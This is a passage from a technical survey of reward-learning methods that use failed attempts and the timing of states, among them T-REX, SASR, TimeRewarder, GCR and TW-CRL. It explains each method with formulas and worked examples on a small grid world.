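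Their test used a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, with high rewards for roads and low ones for trees. A simulated judge scored random walks. Even when the scoring error could be as large as the score itself, nine walks were enough to learn a policy almost 80% as good as the optimal one. With 30 walks and scores rounded to five levels, the policy was more than 80% as good. Performance fell with fewer levels, and a success-or-failure label has only two.

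Rankings demand less of the judge. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which trains a neural-network reward $r$ on pairs of trajectories. The model's probability that trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$ is

$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in i} r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in j} r(s)},$$

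and training raises this probability for the pairs in the ranking. Here a failure only shows that an attempt collected less total reward than a better one. That is still enough to exclude the all-zero reward, which fits any set of demonstrations in ordinary IRL.

Because the reward is learned from differences in quality between attempts, an agent trained on it can also outperform the best attempt. Brown and colleagues gave T-REX twelve ranked attempts by partly trained agents in each of eight Atari games, and it beat the best attempt in seven. In Breakout it scored 221.3, while the best attempt scored 32. In Hero it scored 0, while the best attempt scored 13,235. When paid workers supplied the rankings, their pairwise judgements were only 63% to 88% accurate, but T-REX still beat the best attempt in five games.

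Twelve attempts give only 66 pairs, so T-REX mostly trains on short clips. Each clip is given the rank of the attempt it came from, so a good stretch of a bad attempt counts as bad. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the clip from the worse attempt to start no later than the clip from the better one. Without this rule, an advanced stage of the worse attempt could rank below the opening of the better one. The rule improved performance, and they suggest it favours rewards that increase as the game progresses.

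### Half-spaces of possible rewards

Bayesian IRL gives every possible reward function a probability, which is higher for reward functions under which the demonstrated actions have high value. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended it to failed demonstrations.

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted features that an agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the demonstrated action $a_t$ was optimal, the reward weights $w$ must satisfy

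$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s_t, a_t) - \mu(s_t, a')\big) \ge 0$$

for every alternative action $a'$. Each inequality cuts the space of weights in two with a flat boundary and keeps one side, a half-space. In the fifteen-cell room, the successful attempt moves right at B3, so its half-spaces contain the weights that value moving right at least as much as moving up. The failed attempt moves up at B3, and its half-spaces contain the weights with the opposite preference.

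The method collects the directions of these boundaries for the successes, $N_D$, and for the failures, $N_F$. It then does the same for the actions that the current policy would take in those states, which gives $N_{D,\pi}$ and $N_{F,\pi}$. A similarity score between 0 and 1 compares the sets:

$$\Delta U = \mathrm{sim}(N_D, N_{D,\pi}) - \mathrm{sim}(N_F, N_{F,\pi}).$$

The log-likelihood of a reward is, up to a constant, $\alpha \sum Q(s_t, a_t) + \beta\,\Delta U$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. An algorithm proposes small random changes to the reward's parameters $w$ and accepts or rejects each change based on how probable the new reward is. So the method takes a failure to show that the policy should not satisfy the same constraints as the failed actions.

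Oddly, the first sum includes the failed demonstrations too, so a reward becomes more probable if it assigns high value to the actions in them. This makes some sense because Xie and colleagues observed that failed grasps usually differ from successful ones only in the last few steps, when the fingers touch the object slightly off a stable grip. But $\Delta U$ uses every step of a failure and can't single out those last few.

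People controlling a virtual robot made 120 attempts at grasping a cuboid and 120 at grasping a mug. A physics engine labelled 33 of the cuboid attempts and 44 of the mug attempts as failures. Unlike the failures used to test IRLF, these came from people who were trying to succeed. With two successes for every failure, the mean squared error relative to the successful demonstrations was 0.78% for the cuboid and 3.12% for the mug. Bayesian IRL, which used only the successes, had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%.

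The smaller amount of data that Bayesian IRL received probably does not explain the difference. When the share of successes rose from a half to four fifths, the method's error on the cuboid fell only from 8.00% to 7.20%. However, the errors are differences in a reward that Xie and colleagues defined from hand positions in the successful demonstrations, so they measure resemblance to those demonstrations, not how often the robot achieved a stable grasp.

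### Success rates

Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, present SASR, a method for sparse-reward tasks that learns from the agent's own attempts, without a demonstrator. It counts how often each state has occurred in successful attempts, $N_S$, and in failed ones, $N_F$, and adds a bonus based on the success rate $N_S/(N_S + N_F)$. A failed attempt counts as evidence that every state in it is less likely to lead to success.

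A rate based on two or three visits is unreliable, so SASR draws the bonus at random from a Beta distribution:

$$R(s) = R_{\text{env}}(s) + \lambda f(x), \qquad x \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(N_S(s) + 1,\; N_F(s) + 1\big).$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the task's own reward, $f$ rescales the draw and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the result. The draw has mean $(N_S+1)/(N_S+N_F+2)$, which is one half for an unvisited state. Since most early attempts fail, the mean for visited states soon falls below one half, which gives the agent a reason to explore elsewhere. As visits accumulate, the draws settle around the observed success rate. In continuous spaces, where the same state rarely recurs, nearby states contribute to each other's counts.

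On AntStand, where a simulated four-legged robot has to stand up, SASR had an average return of 94.9, against 31.6 for soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm it builds on. On RobotReach it lost to ReLara, a method in which a second agent generates extra rewards, by 170.2 to 187.9. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the target's random position in each episode and to ReLara's use of the agent's actions as well as its states. (SASR also appears in TW-CRL's maze experiments.)

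### Rewards for being unlike a failure

Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, turn the idea of GAIL around. Their discriminator $D(s,a)$ separates the learner's behaviour from failures instead of from an expert's, and the learner earns more reward when the two are easy to tell apart:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda_1 \log D(s,a).$$

The first term is absent when the task gives no reward. Another term favours actions that score better under $r'$ than the policy's average. (The sign in the printed objective would train the discriminator the wrong way round, but the description makes the intention clear.) The method needs no expert. A random policy produced the behaviour, and users with a basic understanding of each task judged which behaviour had failed.

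On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the method's average return was 4,944, compared with 3,039 for GAIL and 3,366 for POfD, another method that learns from expert demonstrations. On Hopper, GAIL's return was higher, at 3,571 compared with 3,488. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms that used neither failures nor expert data scored higher than the method on three of the six tasks: HalfCheetah, HumanoidStandup and Pendulum. Wu and Cao suggest that failures contain little information in simple tasks, and note that people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

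A more basic limit is that an agent can differ from a failure in many ways, most of them useless. For example, standing on the bare floor at B1 differs as much from the failed walk to the obstacle as standing on the goal does. Only the sparse task reward distinguishes the two, so the agent still has to find the goal.

### How far failures narrow down the reward

Another approach keeps every reward function that fits the demonstrations and measures how much each new demonstrator shrinks this feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, each worse than the optimal expert by at most a known amount $\xi$. In a two-state example, the optimal expert chooses action $A_1$ and the weaker one chooses $A_2$. The optimal expert's choice implies that $A_1$ yields at least as much reward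 as $A_2$, and the weaker expert's choice implies that the difference is at most $\xi$.

So a weaker expert helps by limiting how bad their own actions can be. If that limit, $\xi$, is as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest return possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1, it rules out no reward functions. Poiani and colleagues conclude that weaker experts are most informative when they act differently from the best one but perform nearly as well. A complete failure performs far worse than the best expert, so it is among the least informative demonstrations.

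Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Let $d_k$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each combination of state and action. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all combinations. The suboptimality of $d$ under a reward $r$ is the gap to the best achievable return:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d) = \max_{d'} r \cdot d' - r \cdot d.$$

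Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit $\varepsilon_k$, and the feasible set contains the rewards that respect all the limits:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : \mathrm{SubOpt}(r, d_k) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k \,\}.$$

Adding a demonstrator can't enlarge this set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the newcomer would do worse than the declared limit $\varepsilon$ allows. It is sufficient that $\varepsilon < \alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of combinations already visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time the newcomer spends on combinations nobody has visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and the newcomer spends half the time on new ones, any limit below 0.025 guarantees that the set shrinks.

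They then measure how well the set identifies the right behaviour, by taking the worst suboptimality of the truly optimal policy $d^*$ under any remaining reward. Provided that the declared limits are true, two results bound this gap:

- For any weighted average $(d, \varepsilon)$ of the demonstrators and their limits, the gap is at most $\lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon$. The demonstrators must therefore come close to the optimum, at least on average.
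- The gap can also be small when every demonstrator is poor. For each reward that makes $d^*$ more than $\delta$ suboptimal, the data must include a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. The proof requires that, under some correct reward, this demonstrator's suboptimality is within $\delta$ of the declared limit. A wrong reward that increases the optimal policy's advantage over the demonstrator then breaks the limit, and the gap is at most $\delta$.

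The second result is more relevant to failures, and it depends on knowing almost exactly how suboptimal a demonstrator is. A demonstrator who is 0.6 suboptimal can be useful if the declared limit is 0.6, but not if it is 1, because every reward satisfies a limit of 1. A failure label gives only a lower bound on how bad an attempt was, whereas these constraints require an upper bound.

Kim and colleagues' method could use a failed trajectory in two places. It allows constraints of the form $r \cdot (d_i - d_j) \ge \varepsilon_{ij}$, which require one demonstrator to outperform another by at least a given margin. It also chooses a single reward from the feasible set by maximising the demonstrators' average advantage over a baseline policy known to be much worse.

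They tested the second result on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the suboptimality of the best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the average of many poor demonstrations.

They also constructed a case with three actions in which T-REX fails. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two mostly take the second, and one takes the third. The ranking only places the first three demonstrators above the last. T-REX puts all the reward on the second action because that best explains two of the three comparisons. The case is a little unfair, since only the feasible-set method uses the information that the first demonstrator is optimal. In practice the limits are often unknown, and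 Kim and colleagues then treat them as settings to tune.

### Failures of the reward model

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" in a different sense in *Learning from Failures*. They try to recover the reward behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a language model for outputs of the kind that people prefer. Their data are pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from the model before RLHF and one from after it, and they treat the later output as preferred.

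In Failure-Aware IRL, a failure is a pair of outputs that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The error is in the reward model, and both outputs may be fine. The algorithm finds these failures during training, and a pair stops being one when the reward improves, whereas in IRLF a person supplies the failed trajectories in advance and the set stays fixed. Failure-Aware IRL also has no sequence of states, because it treats a whole output as a single action.

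The reward has two parts, $R = R_D + R_F$. $R_D$ learns from all pairs, and $R_F$ corrects the failures. In one version, the preferred output must score higher by a margin $M$, and the penalty is $\max(0, M - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the actual difference. The margin is larger for failures.

Patel and colleagues prove that the larger margin shrinks the set of feasible rewards. But the reward in the theorem is linear, so any weights that rank all pairs correctly will meet any margin once they are multiplied by a large enough number. Scaling the weights doesn't change how the reward ranks outputs. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the larger margin in this version rules out no ranking that was possible before, and any benefit must come from how training chooses among the rewards.

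In the experiments, the hidden reward penalised toxic text. Retraining a small model with the recovered reward reduced its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% using the reward from standard IRL and 4% using the true reward. Evidence that the recovered reward was closer to the true one than standard IRL's is mixed. The table below gives results for the maximum-entropy versions on another model. F1 measures accuracy in classifying outputs. STARC measures distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale, so a lower STARC is better.

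| Method | F1 | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from the reward's own margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that finds failures without labels classifies best, but it learns a reward further from the true one than standard IRL does. According to the paper's text, this version has the lowest STARC error, but the paper's table contradicts this.

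### Blame for harmless states

Methods that start from failed trajectories have one label to cover every step of a trajectory. The next table shows how these methods assign blame across the cells of the fifteen-cell room. It gives each cell its own feature and uses only two trajectories. The successful one visits A3, B3 and then C3 twice, and the failed one visits A3, B3, B4 and the obstacle at B5. B4 is bare floor with a true reward of 0. The regressions receive the true discounted scores, 1.539 for the success and −0.729 for the failure. The T-REX rows show one update from zero with a step size of 1, and the SASR row shows the average draw.

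| Method | A3 | B3 | B4 | Obstacle | Goal | Unvisited cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, smallest weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.46 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Regression, LASSO | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| T-REX, whole trajectories | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| T-REX, two-step clips | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0 |
| SASR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

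No method penalizes the obstacle more than B4, and in three of the five rows the obstacle's penalty is smaller. In the regressions, this is because of discounting. The agent reached B4 one step before the obstacle, so a smaller negative weight on B4 explains the same low score, and LASSO assigns the entire penalty to B4. With clips, the obstacle's penalty is smaller because the obstacle, as the final state of the attempt, appears in only one clip, while B4 appears in two.

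A3 and B3 get little of the blame for failure because the successful attempt visits them too, but they get more when failures are common. If SASR has seen 2 successes and 98 failures, all starting at A3, the average draw for A3 is 3/102, or about 0.03, even though every route to the goal begins there. This figure uses the plain counts in SASR's pseudocode. The paper's formula for continuous states adjusts for the number of successes and failures, and would give about one half. Wu and Cao's discriminator has a similar problem with actions. If the learner moves right from A3 as often as the failed attempts do, $D$ is one half and the move is penalized by $0.69\lambda_1$, although the successful attempt starts with the same move.

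More data can help, because a success that passes through B4 would clear it of blame. Ma and colleagues store only a fraction of the states in each attempt, partly because states near the start are repetitive and uninformative. They acknowledge that SASR ignores that some states in a trajectory matter more than others.

MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the user mark individual steps. They model the label of a trajectory as the result of hidden judgements $x_i$ of its steps, each +1 or −1:

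$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\varphi \sum_i x_i\big)}.$$

In a small grid world, the learner received one eight-step trajectory that reached the goal but crossed a forbidden cell, with that one step marked as bad. The learned policy reached the goal and avoided the forbidden cells. Without such marks, the model works like a majority vote. With $\varphi = 1$, the setting MacGlashan and colleagues used, it gives an attempt with three good steps and one fatal one only a 12% chance of being labelled a failure. When an attempt is labelled a failure, the model therefore still tends to infer that several steps were bad. Marking the fatal step avoids this, but someone has to find that step in each failed attempt.

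## Rewards learned from the order of events

Marking individual steps by hand takes work, but in a successful attempt, the time of each step can serve as its label. If the demonstrator makes steady progress, a state's position in the attempt indicates how much of the task is done, and a network can learn a reward that rises with that progress.

This assumes that later means closer to the goal. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, describe a case where the assumption holds exactly. Suppose that moves never fail and that each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal. An optimal demonstrator takes the shortest route, so the best return still available at step $t$ is minus the number of steps left:

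$$V^*(s_t) = -(T - 1 - t).$$

For such a demonstrator, the step numbers give the value of every state on the route, up to a constant, but real demonstrators hesitate and wander.

### A detour and a pause

In the fifteen-cell room, suppose a successful attempt goes from A3 through A2, B2 and B3 to the goal at C3. A2 is three moves from the goal and A3 is only two, but A2 gets the higher label because it comes later. A reward trained on this attempt encourages the agent to move from A3 to A2, away from the goal.

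Now suppose the demonstrator stands on A3 for three steps and then walks straight to the goal. A3 receives the labels 0, 1 and 2, and a network whose only input is the current state can at best predict their average. The pause also raises the labels of later cells, so B3 gets 3 instead of 1.

Returning to an earlier state causes a similar conflict. A camera records almost the same picture when a hand reaches for a drawer and when it withdraws after putting something inside. In an example by Liu and colleagues, this picture occurs four steps before the end and again one step before the end, so the model learns a distance of about 2.5. The frame after the first occurrence is three steps from the end, so real progress looks like a step backwards. They suggest giving the model a short history of frames, which would tell the two moments apart. (Navigation tasks that require backtracking have the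 same problem.)

### Matching a demonstration in order

Some methods compare a new attempt with a demonstration directly. Optimal transport matches the frames of the two videos at the lowest total cost, where the cost $c$ is small for frames that look alike. If $\mu^*(i,j)$ is the share of the learner's frame $i$ matched with the expert's frame $j$, the reward at step $i$ is

$$r_i = -\sum_j c(o_i, o^E_j)\,\mu^*(i,j).$$

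In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that this reward ignores order. Suppose the demonstration is $(o_1, o_1, o_2)$ and the learner produces $(o_1, o_2, o_1)$, moving to the second state and then back. Each frame can still be matched to an identical frame in the demonstration, so the learner gets the same reward as for a perfect imitation.

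Their method, TemporalOT, allows a match only if the two step numbers differ by at most $k$. With $k = 0$, the learner's second and third frames each have to match the wrong picture. If a mismatch costs 1 and each frame carries a third of the weight, the total reward falls from 0 to −2/3. With $k = 1$, both frames can match the right pictures again and the penalty disappears, so the method only penalizes frames that are more than $k$ steps out of place. Fu and colleagues set $k$ to 10. They also average each cost over three consecutive frames to reduce the noise in single-frame comparisons.

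TemporalOT was tested on nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with two demonstration videos per task and no task reward. It succeeded in 61.1% of trials on average. The next best method, which uses ordinary optimal transport and adjusts the discount factor during training, succeeded in 35.9%. TemporalOT did worse than this method only at pushing a cylinder, where it succeeded in 8.4% of trials against 17.2%.

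The window relies on the learner and expert moving at about the same speed. When Fu and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth frame of the basketball demonstrations, success fell from 94.4% to 91.8%, 77.2% and 43.8%, respectively. They attribute the drop partly to missing important frames.

Uneven speed does more damage. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, left the first fifth of each demonstration unchanged and sped up the rest five to ten times. On ten Meta-World tasks, TemporalOT's average return was 11% of the expert's. TemporalOT matches every demonstration frame to an equal share of the agent's time, so agents lingered over the early frames and often ran out of time.

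Their alternative, ORCA, rewards the learner for reaching the demonstration's frames in the right order, however long each takes. Let $p_t(j)$ be the estimated probability that the learner is at demonstration frame $j$ at step $t$. The probability $q_t(j)$ of having covered the first $j$ frames in order by then is

$$q_t(j) = \max\big(q_{t-1}(j),\; p_t(j)\,q_t(j-1)\big).$$

The first term keeps what the learner has already covered, and the second adds frame $j$ if the earlier frames are covered. The final reward also requires the learner to stay at the last frame. ORCA's average return on the altered demonstrations was 0.50.

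However, ignoring time can hurt performance. On demonstrations at normal speed, ORCA scored only 0.33 when trained from scratch, compared with 0.57 when the first half of training used TemporalOT's reward. In one task, the agent trained from scratch pushed a bottle without first picking up the stick it was supposed to use. The agent received partial credit just because the arm started near the stick.

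### The distance between two frames

TimeRewarder, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a network to predict how far apart two frames of a successful video are. For frames $u$ and $v$, the label is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}.$$

Training uses pairs of frames in both orders, so the labels run from −1 to 1 and undoing progress gets a negative label. In a new attempt, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next one. Because this reward depends on neighbouring frames, training draws close pairs more often, with probability proportional to $1/|v-u|$.

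Liu and colleagues used 100 videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks. Their agents, unlike those of Fu and colleagues, also received a signal when they succeeded. With 200,000 interactions per task, TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. TemporalOT's success rate was near zero. Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the starting positions, and they argue that matching frames works only when the learner and expert start in nearly the same positions.

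Performance dropped sharply without the reversed pairs on two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the model counted a failed grasp as partial progress. A simpler version that predicted a single frame's position as a fraction of the video also did worse than the full method.

### Three kinds of label at different speeds

A label can be the absolute step number, the fraction of the trajectory completed, or the distance between two states, measured in steps or as a fraction of the whole trajectory. The next table gives the labels for B3, and for the move from B3 to the goal, in four successful walks. The half-speed walk has an extra frame halfway between neighbouring cells.

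| Walk | Step number at B3 | Fraction at B3 | B3 to goal, in steps | B3 to goal, as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Direct, half speed | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two extra steps on A3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Detour through A2 and B2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |

Absolute step numbers are the least reliable labels. The goal is labeled 2 in the direct walk, so B3 gets the same label as the goal at half speed and a higher one after a pause. Fractions are unaffected by a uniform change of speed, but a pause changes them. Distances in steps change with speed, but a pause affects only the pairs that span it. TimeRewarder's distances are fractions, so a pause anywhere in the video shrinks the label for every other move. Moves in the right direction still get positive labels, however, and a positive reward is often enough to guide the agent. All of these labeling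 methods fail on the detour, because they treat the step from A3 to A2 as progress.

Such errors are large in practice. *SARM* (2025) reports that, in demonstrations of folding a T-shirt, the same fully flattened shirt can receive fractions from 0.2 to 0.8. It addresses this by dividing the task into stages and measuring the fraction within each stage, so a slow start no longer shifts the labels for later stages.

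Another remedy is to use time only for ranking. Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier method of theirs that reversed the usual discounting so that late states counted more. The new method, TEXB-IRL, labels state $k$ of an expert trajectory with $t_k = k/T$ and compares pairs within that trajectory. For a later state $s_j$ and an earlier one $s_i$, the loss is

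$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big[\alpha(t_j - t_i) - (r(s_j) - r(s_i))\big]\Big).$$

The loss is small if the reward rises by clearly more than $\alpha(t_j - t_i)$. In the table's direct walk, the reward has to rise by at least $\alpha/3$ between B3 and the goal. In the walk with the pause, it has to rise by at least $\alpha/5$ after the pause. Any rise above $\alpha/3$ meets both conditions, whereas exact labels for the two walks would contradict each other. The method discards pairs of nearly identical states, so the pause produces no comparisons. A second loss requires expert states to score higher than the states the current policy visits.

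Naranjo-Campos and colleagues compared TEXB-IRL with TW-CRL and two other methods on balancing a pendulum and on reaching with a simulated robot arm. On the pendulum, TW-CRL's final performance was similar to that of the other methods, but its performance oscillated throughout training. On the reaching task, TW-CRL settled at a lower level, while TEXB-IRL eventually matched the other two methods. The researchers suggest that ranking states is more robust than learning from success and failure labels. The results are preliminary, and neither task has an obvious trap state, which is where failure labels should help most.

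### Adding failures

TemporalOT, ORCA, TimeRewarder and TEXB-IRL learn from successes only. A reward that rises along successful videos can be inaccurate for states those videos never show. *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that is supposed to lift a block. A model trained only on successes gave a high value to a state where the arm was in the right final pose but the block was still on the table. Learners tend to find such states because they are easier to reach than the goal.

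Goal-Contrastive Rewards (GCR) corrects this with the learner's own failures. It trains a similarity score $S$ between images by minimising the average of

$$L_{\text{value}} - \omega_1 S(g, g') + \omega_2 S(g, g_{\text{neg}}).$$

The first term, from the earlier method VIP, makes similarity to the goal rise along successful videos. The second pulls together goal images $g$ and $g'$ from different successes. The third pushes the goal away from $g_{\text{neg}}$, a frame from the last part of a recent failed attempt. GCR rescales $S$ to between 0 and 1, where it approximates $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps left. At each step, the learner's reward is the increase in this value plus the sparse task reward.

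GCR learned all four simulated tasks in the main comparison, although it learned to stack blocks in only one of four runs. The value term alone learned only the simplest lifting task, even when its training continued on the learner's new attempts. On real robots, GCR learned to open a drawer, lift a soft toy and open a kettle in one to two hours each, while sparse rewards alone did not succeed.

The choice of frames also affects which states GCR penalizes. If GCR takes the last quarter of the failed walk through B3 and B4 to the obstacle, only the obstacle counts as a negative example. The methods compared on this walk in the previous section penalized B4 at least as much as the obstacle. *TW-CRL* (2025) also relies on timing, assuming that later states in a failed attempt are more likely to be trap states. GCR makes only the weaker assumption that the last frames of a failure do not show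 the finished task.

TimeRewarder's reversed videos are a limited substitute for real failures. A successful grasp played backwards shows a gripper letting go of an object, but never one closing on nothing. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several progress models on robot attempts in which a person had taken over to prevent or correct a failure. On a measure of failure detection where 50% is chance, TimeRewarder scored 51.7% in simulation and 49.2% on real robots.

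Their own model, ProgressFlip, scored 65.3% and 69.8%. It predicts the signed number of steps between two frames, up to a fixed maximum, and learns from both takeovers and expert demonstrations. Within the stage of the task where a takeover happens, frames before the takeover count as failure and frames after it count as recovery. Pairs of recovery frames are labeled with exact distances. For pairs of failure frames, the loss is $\max(0, \Delta + m)$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted progress and $m$ is a small margin. This loss trains the model to predict negative progress without specifying how negative it should be beyond the margin.

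Leaving the size open matters because failures set a robot back by different amounts. A stalled robot makes no progress, while one that drops a plate may undo several steps at once. When Gu and colleagues gave failures exact negative distances instead, detection fell from 91.8% to 60.1% in a table-clearing task and from 81.3% to 77.9% in a drink-mixing task. TW-CRL may have the same problem, since it uses the step number to set the exact size of each negative label.

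## How TW-CRL weights states by time

TW-CRL gives every state in a successful attempt a positive label and every state in a failed attempt a negative one. The size of each label is the time weight $w(t)$, which depends only on the step number $t$ and the horizon $T$. *TW-CRL*, by Yuxuan Li and colleagues, presents this weight as the probability that the agent was already in a trap state at step $t$ (for a failure) or already at the goal (for a success). A neural network then learns a reward from the labels.

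(The weight peaks at state $T$, so in this section the states run from 0 to $T$, and an attempt with $T$ moves has $T+1$ states.)

### Trap states

A trap state is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does. Li and colleagues define the set of trap states as

$$S_{\text{trap}} = \Big\{\, s \in S - S_{\text{goal}} \;:\; \sum_{s' \in S_{\text{trap}}} P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \ \text{ for every action } a \,\Big\}.$$

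A trap state is a non-goal state in which every action leads to a trap state with certainty. The equation defines $S_{\text{trap}}$ in terms of itself, and the empty set also satisfies it, so $S_{\text{trap}}$ has to mean the largest set that does. This set contains exactly the states from which the goal is unreachable. An agent in the set can never succeed, because no action leads out of it and it contains no goal state. Conversely, if the goal is unreachable from a state, it is also unreachable from every state that can follow, and all of these states together satisfy the equation.

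In the fifteen-cell room, the obstacle at B5 is not a trap, because the agent can step off it. If B5 were a pit with no way out, it would be a trap state, but B4 would not, since an agent there could still walk right and then down to the goal. The definition doesn't depend on how much time is left, so B4 wouldn't count as a trap even with one move left, when an agent there is certain to fail because the goal is two moves away.

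*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a concept similar to the trap state. A dead-end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain regardless of later treatment, and a patient can reach one well before the record ends. Every state that follows a dead-end is also a dead-end, as with trap states. The paper aims to estimate how likely each available treatment is to lead to a dead-end, whereas TW-CRL's weight depends only on the step number.

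The AAAI 2026 version of *TW-CRL* also uses "trap state" in a looser sense. Early in training, an agent often fails repeatedly in the same regions, including some that a better agent could escape. Li and colleagues therefore extend the term to any state that traps a sizeable fraction of policies and that only a strong enough policy can escape. Some traps come from the environment, as when a robot pushes an object off a table. Others come from the policy, and each weak policy has its own trap region.

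They give no equation for this looser sense, but fixing a policy $\pi$ would provide one. A set $S^\pi$ of non-goal states traps that policy if

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s' \in S^\pi} P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \quad \text{for every } s \in S^\pi.$$

An agent that keeps walking into a wall is trapped in this sense, even though one turn would free it. The set of trap states can therefore change whenever the policy changes. TW-CRL keeps adding new attempts to its data, but the label from an early failure stays the same even after the agent has learned to escape.

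The trap locations are unknown, so Li and colleagues treat the last state of each failed attempt as a trap state. They acknowledge that it may not strictly be one, but argue that it is more likely to be a trap than a random state from the same attempt, because the policy failed to reach the goal from there. The argument is convincing for an agent stuck in a pit, but much less so for one that ran out of time a cell away from the goal.

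### Two versions of the weight

The first version of the method, from April 2025, used the weight

$$w(t) = \frac{t}{T}\, e^{kt/T},$$

with $k = 1$ in the experiments. The weight depends only on $t/T$, the fraction of the attempt completed, so a longer horizon stretches the curve without changing its shape. Halfway through an attempt, the weight is 30% of its final value, and after nine tenths of the attempt it is 81%. The final value is $e^k$, or about 2.72 for $k = 1$, so the labels in this version can lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

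The later version uses

$$w(t) = 1 - \big(1 - f(t)\big)^t, \qquad f(t) = \frac{e^{\alpha t} - 1}{e^{\alpha T} - 1}.$$

The function $f$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 at step $T$, and a larger $\alpha$ delays most of the rise until the end. The weight also runs from 0 to 1. The table compares the two versions for $T = 10$ and shows the first version's weights as a share of their final value.

| Step | First version, $k = 1$ | Later version, $\alpha = 1$ | Later version, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
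|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the later weight is negligible for the first half of the attempt and close to 1 by step 9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it almost reaches its maximum halfway through, so most states in the second half get nearly the same label.

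For the failed walk through A3, B3 and B4 to B5, $T$ is 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the later version labels the four states 0, −0.09, −0.56 and −1. The obstacle, B5, gets nearly twice the penalty of B4, the harmless cell before it. The regressions, T-REX and SASR, which ignore when a state occurred or discount late states, penalized B4 at least as much as the obstacle. B4 still gets more than half the maximum penalty just because the agent crossed it shortly before failing.

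### Deriving the later weight

*TW-CRL* derives the later weight from an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. For a failed attempt, the derivation starts from these assumptions:

1. The last state is a trap state.
2. The first state is not a trap state.
3. An agent that enters a trap never leaves it.
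4. At any given step, the chance of entering a trap is the same from every state outside the traps.
5. This chance, $p$, is also the same at every step.

Li and colleagues state the first two explicitly. The third comes from the strict definition of a trap, and the last two are needed for the algebra.

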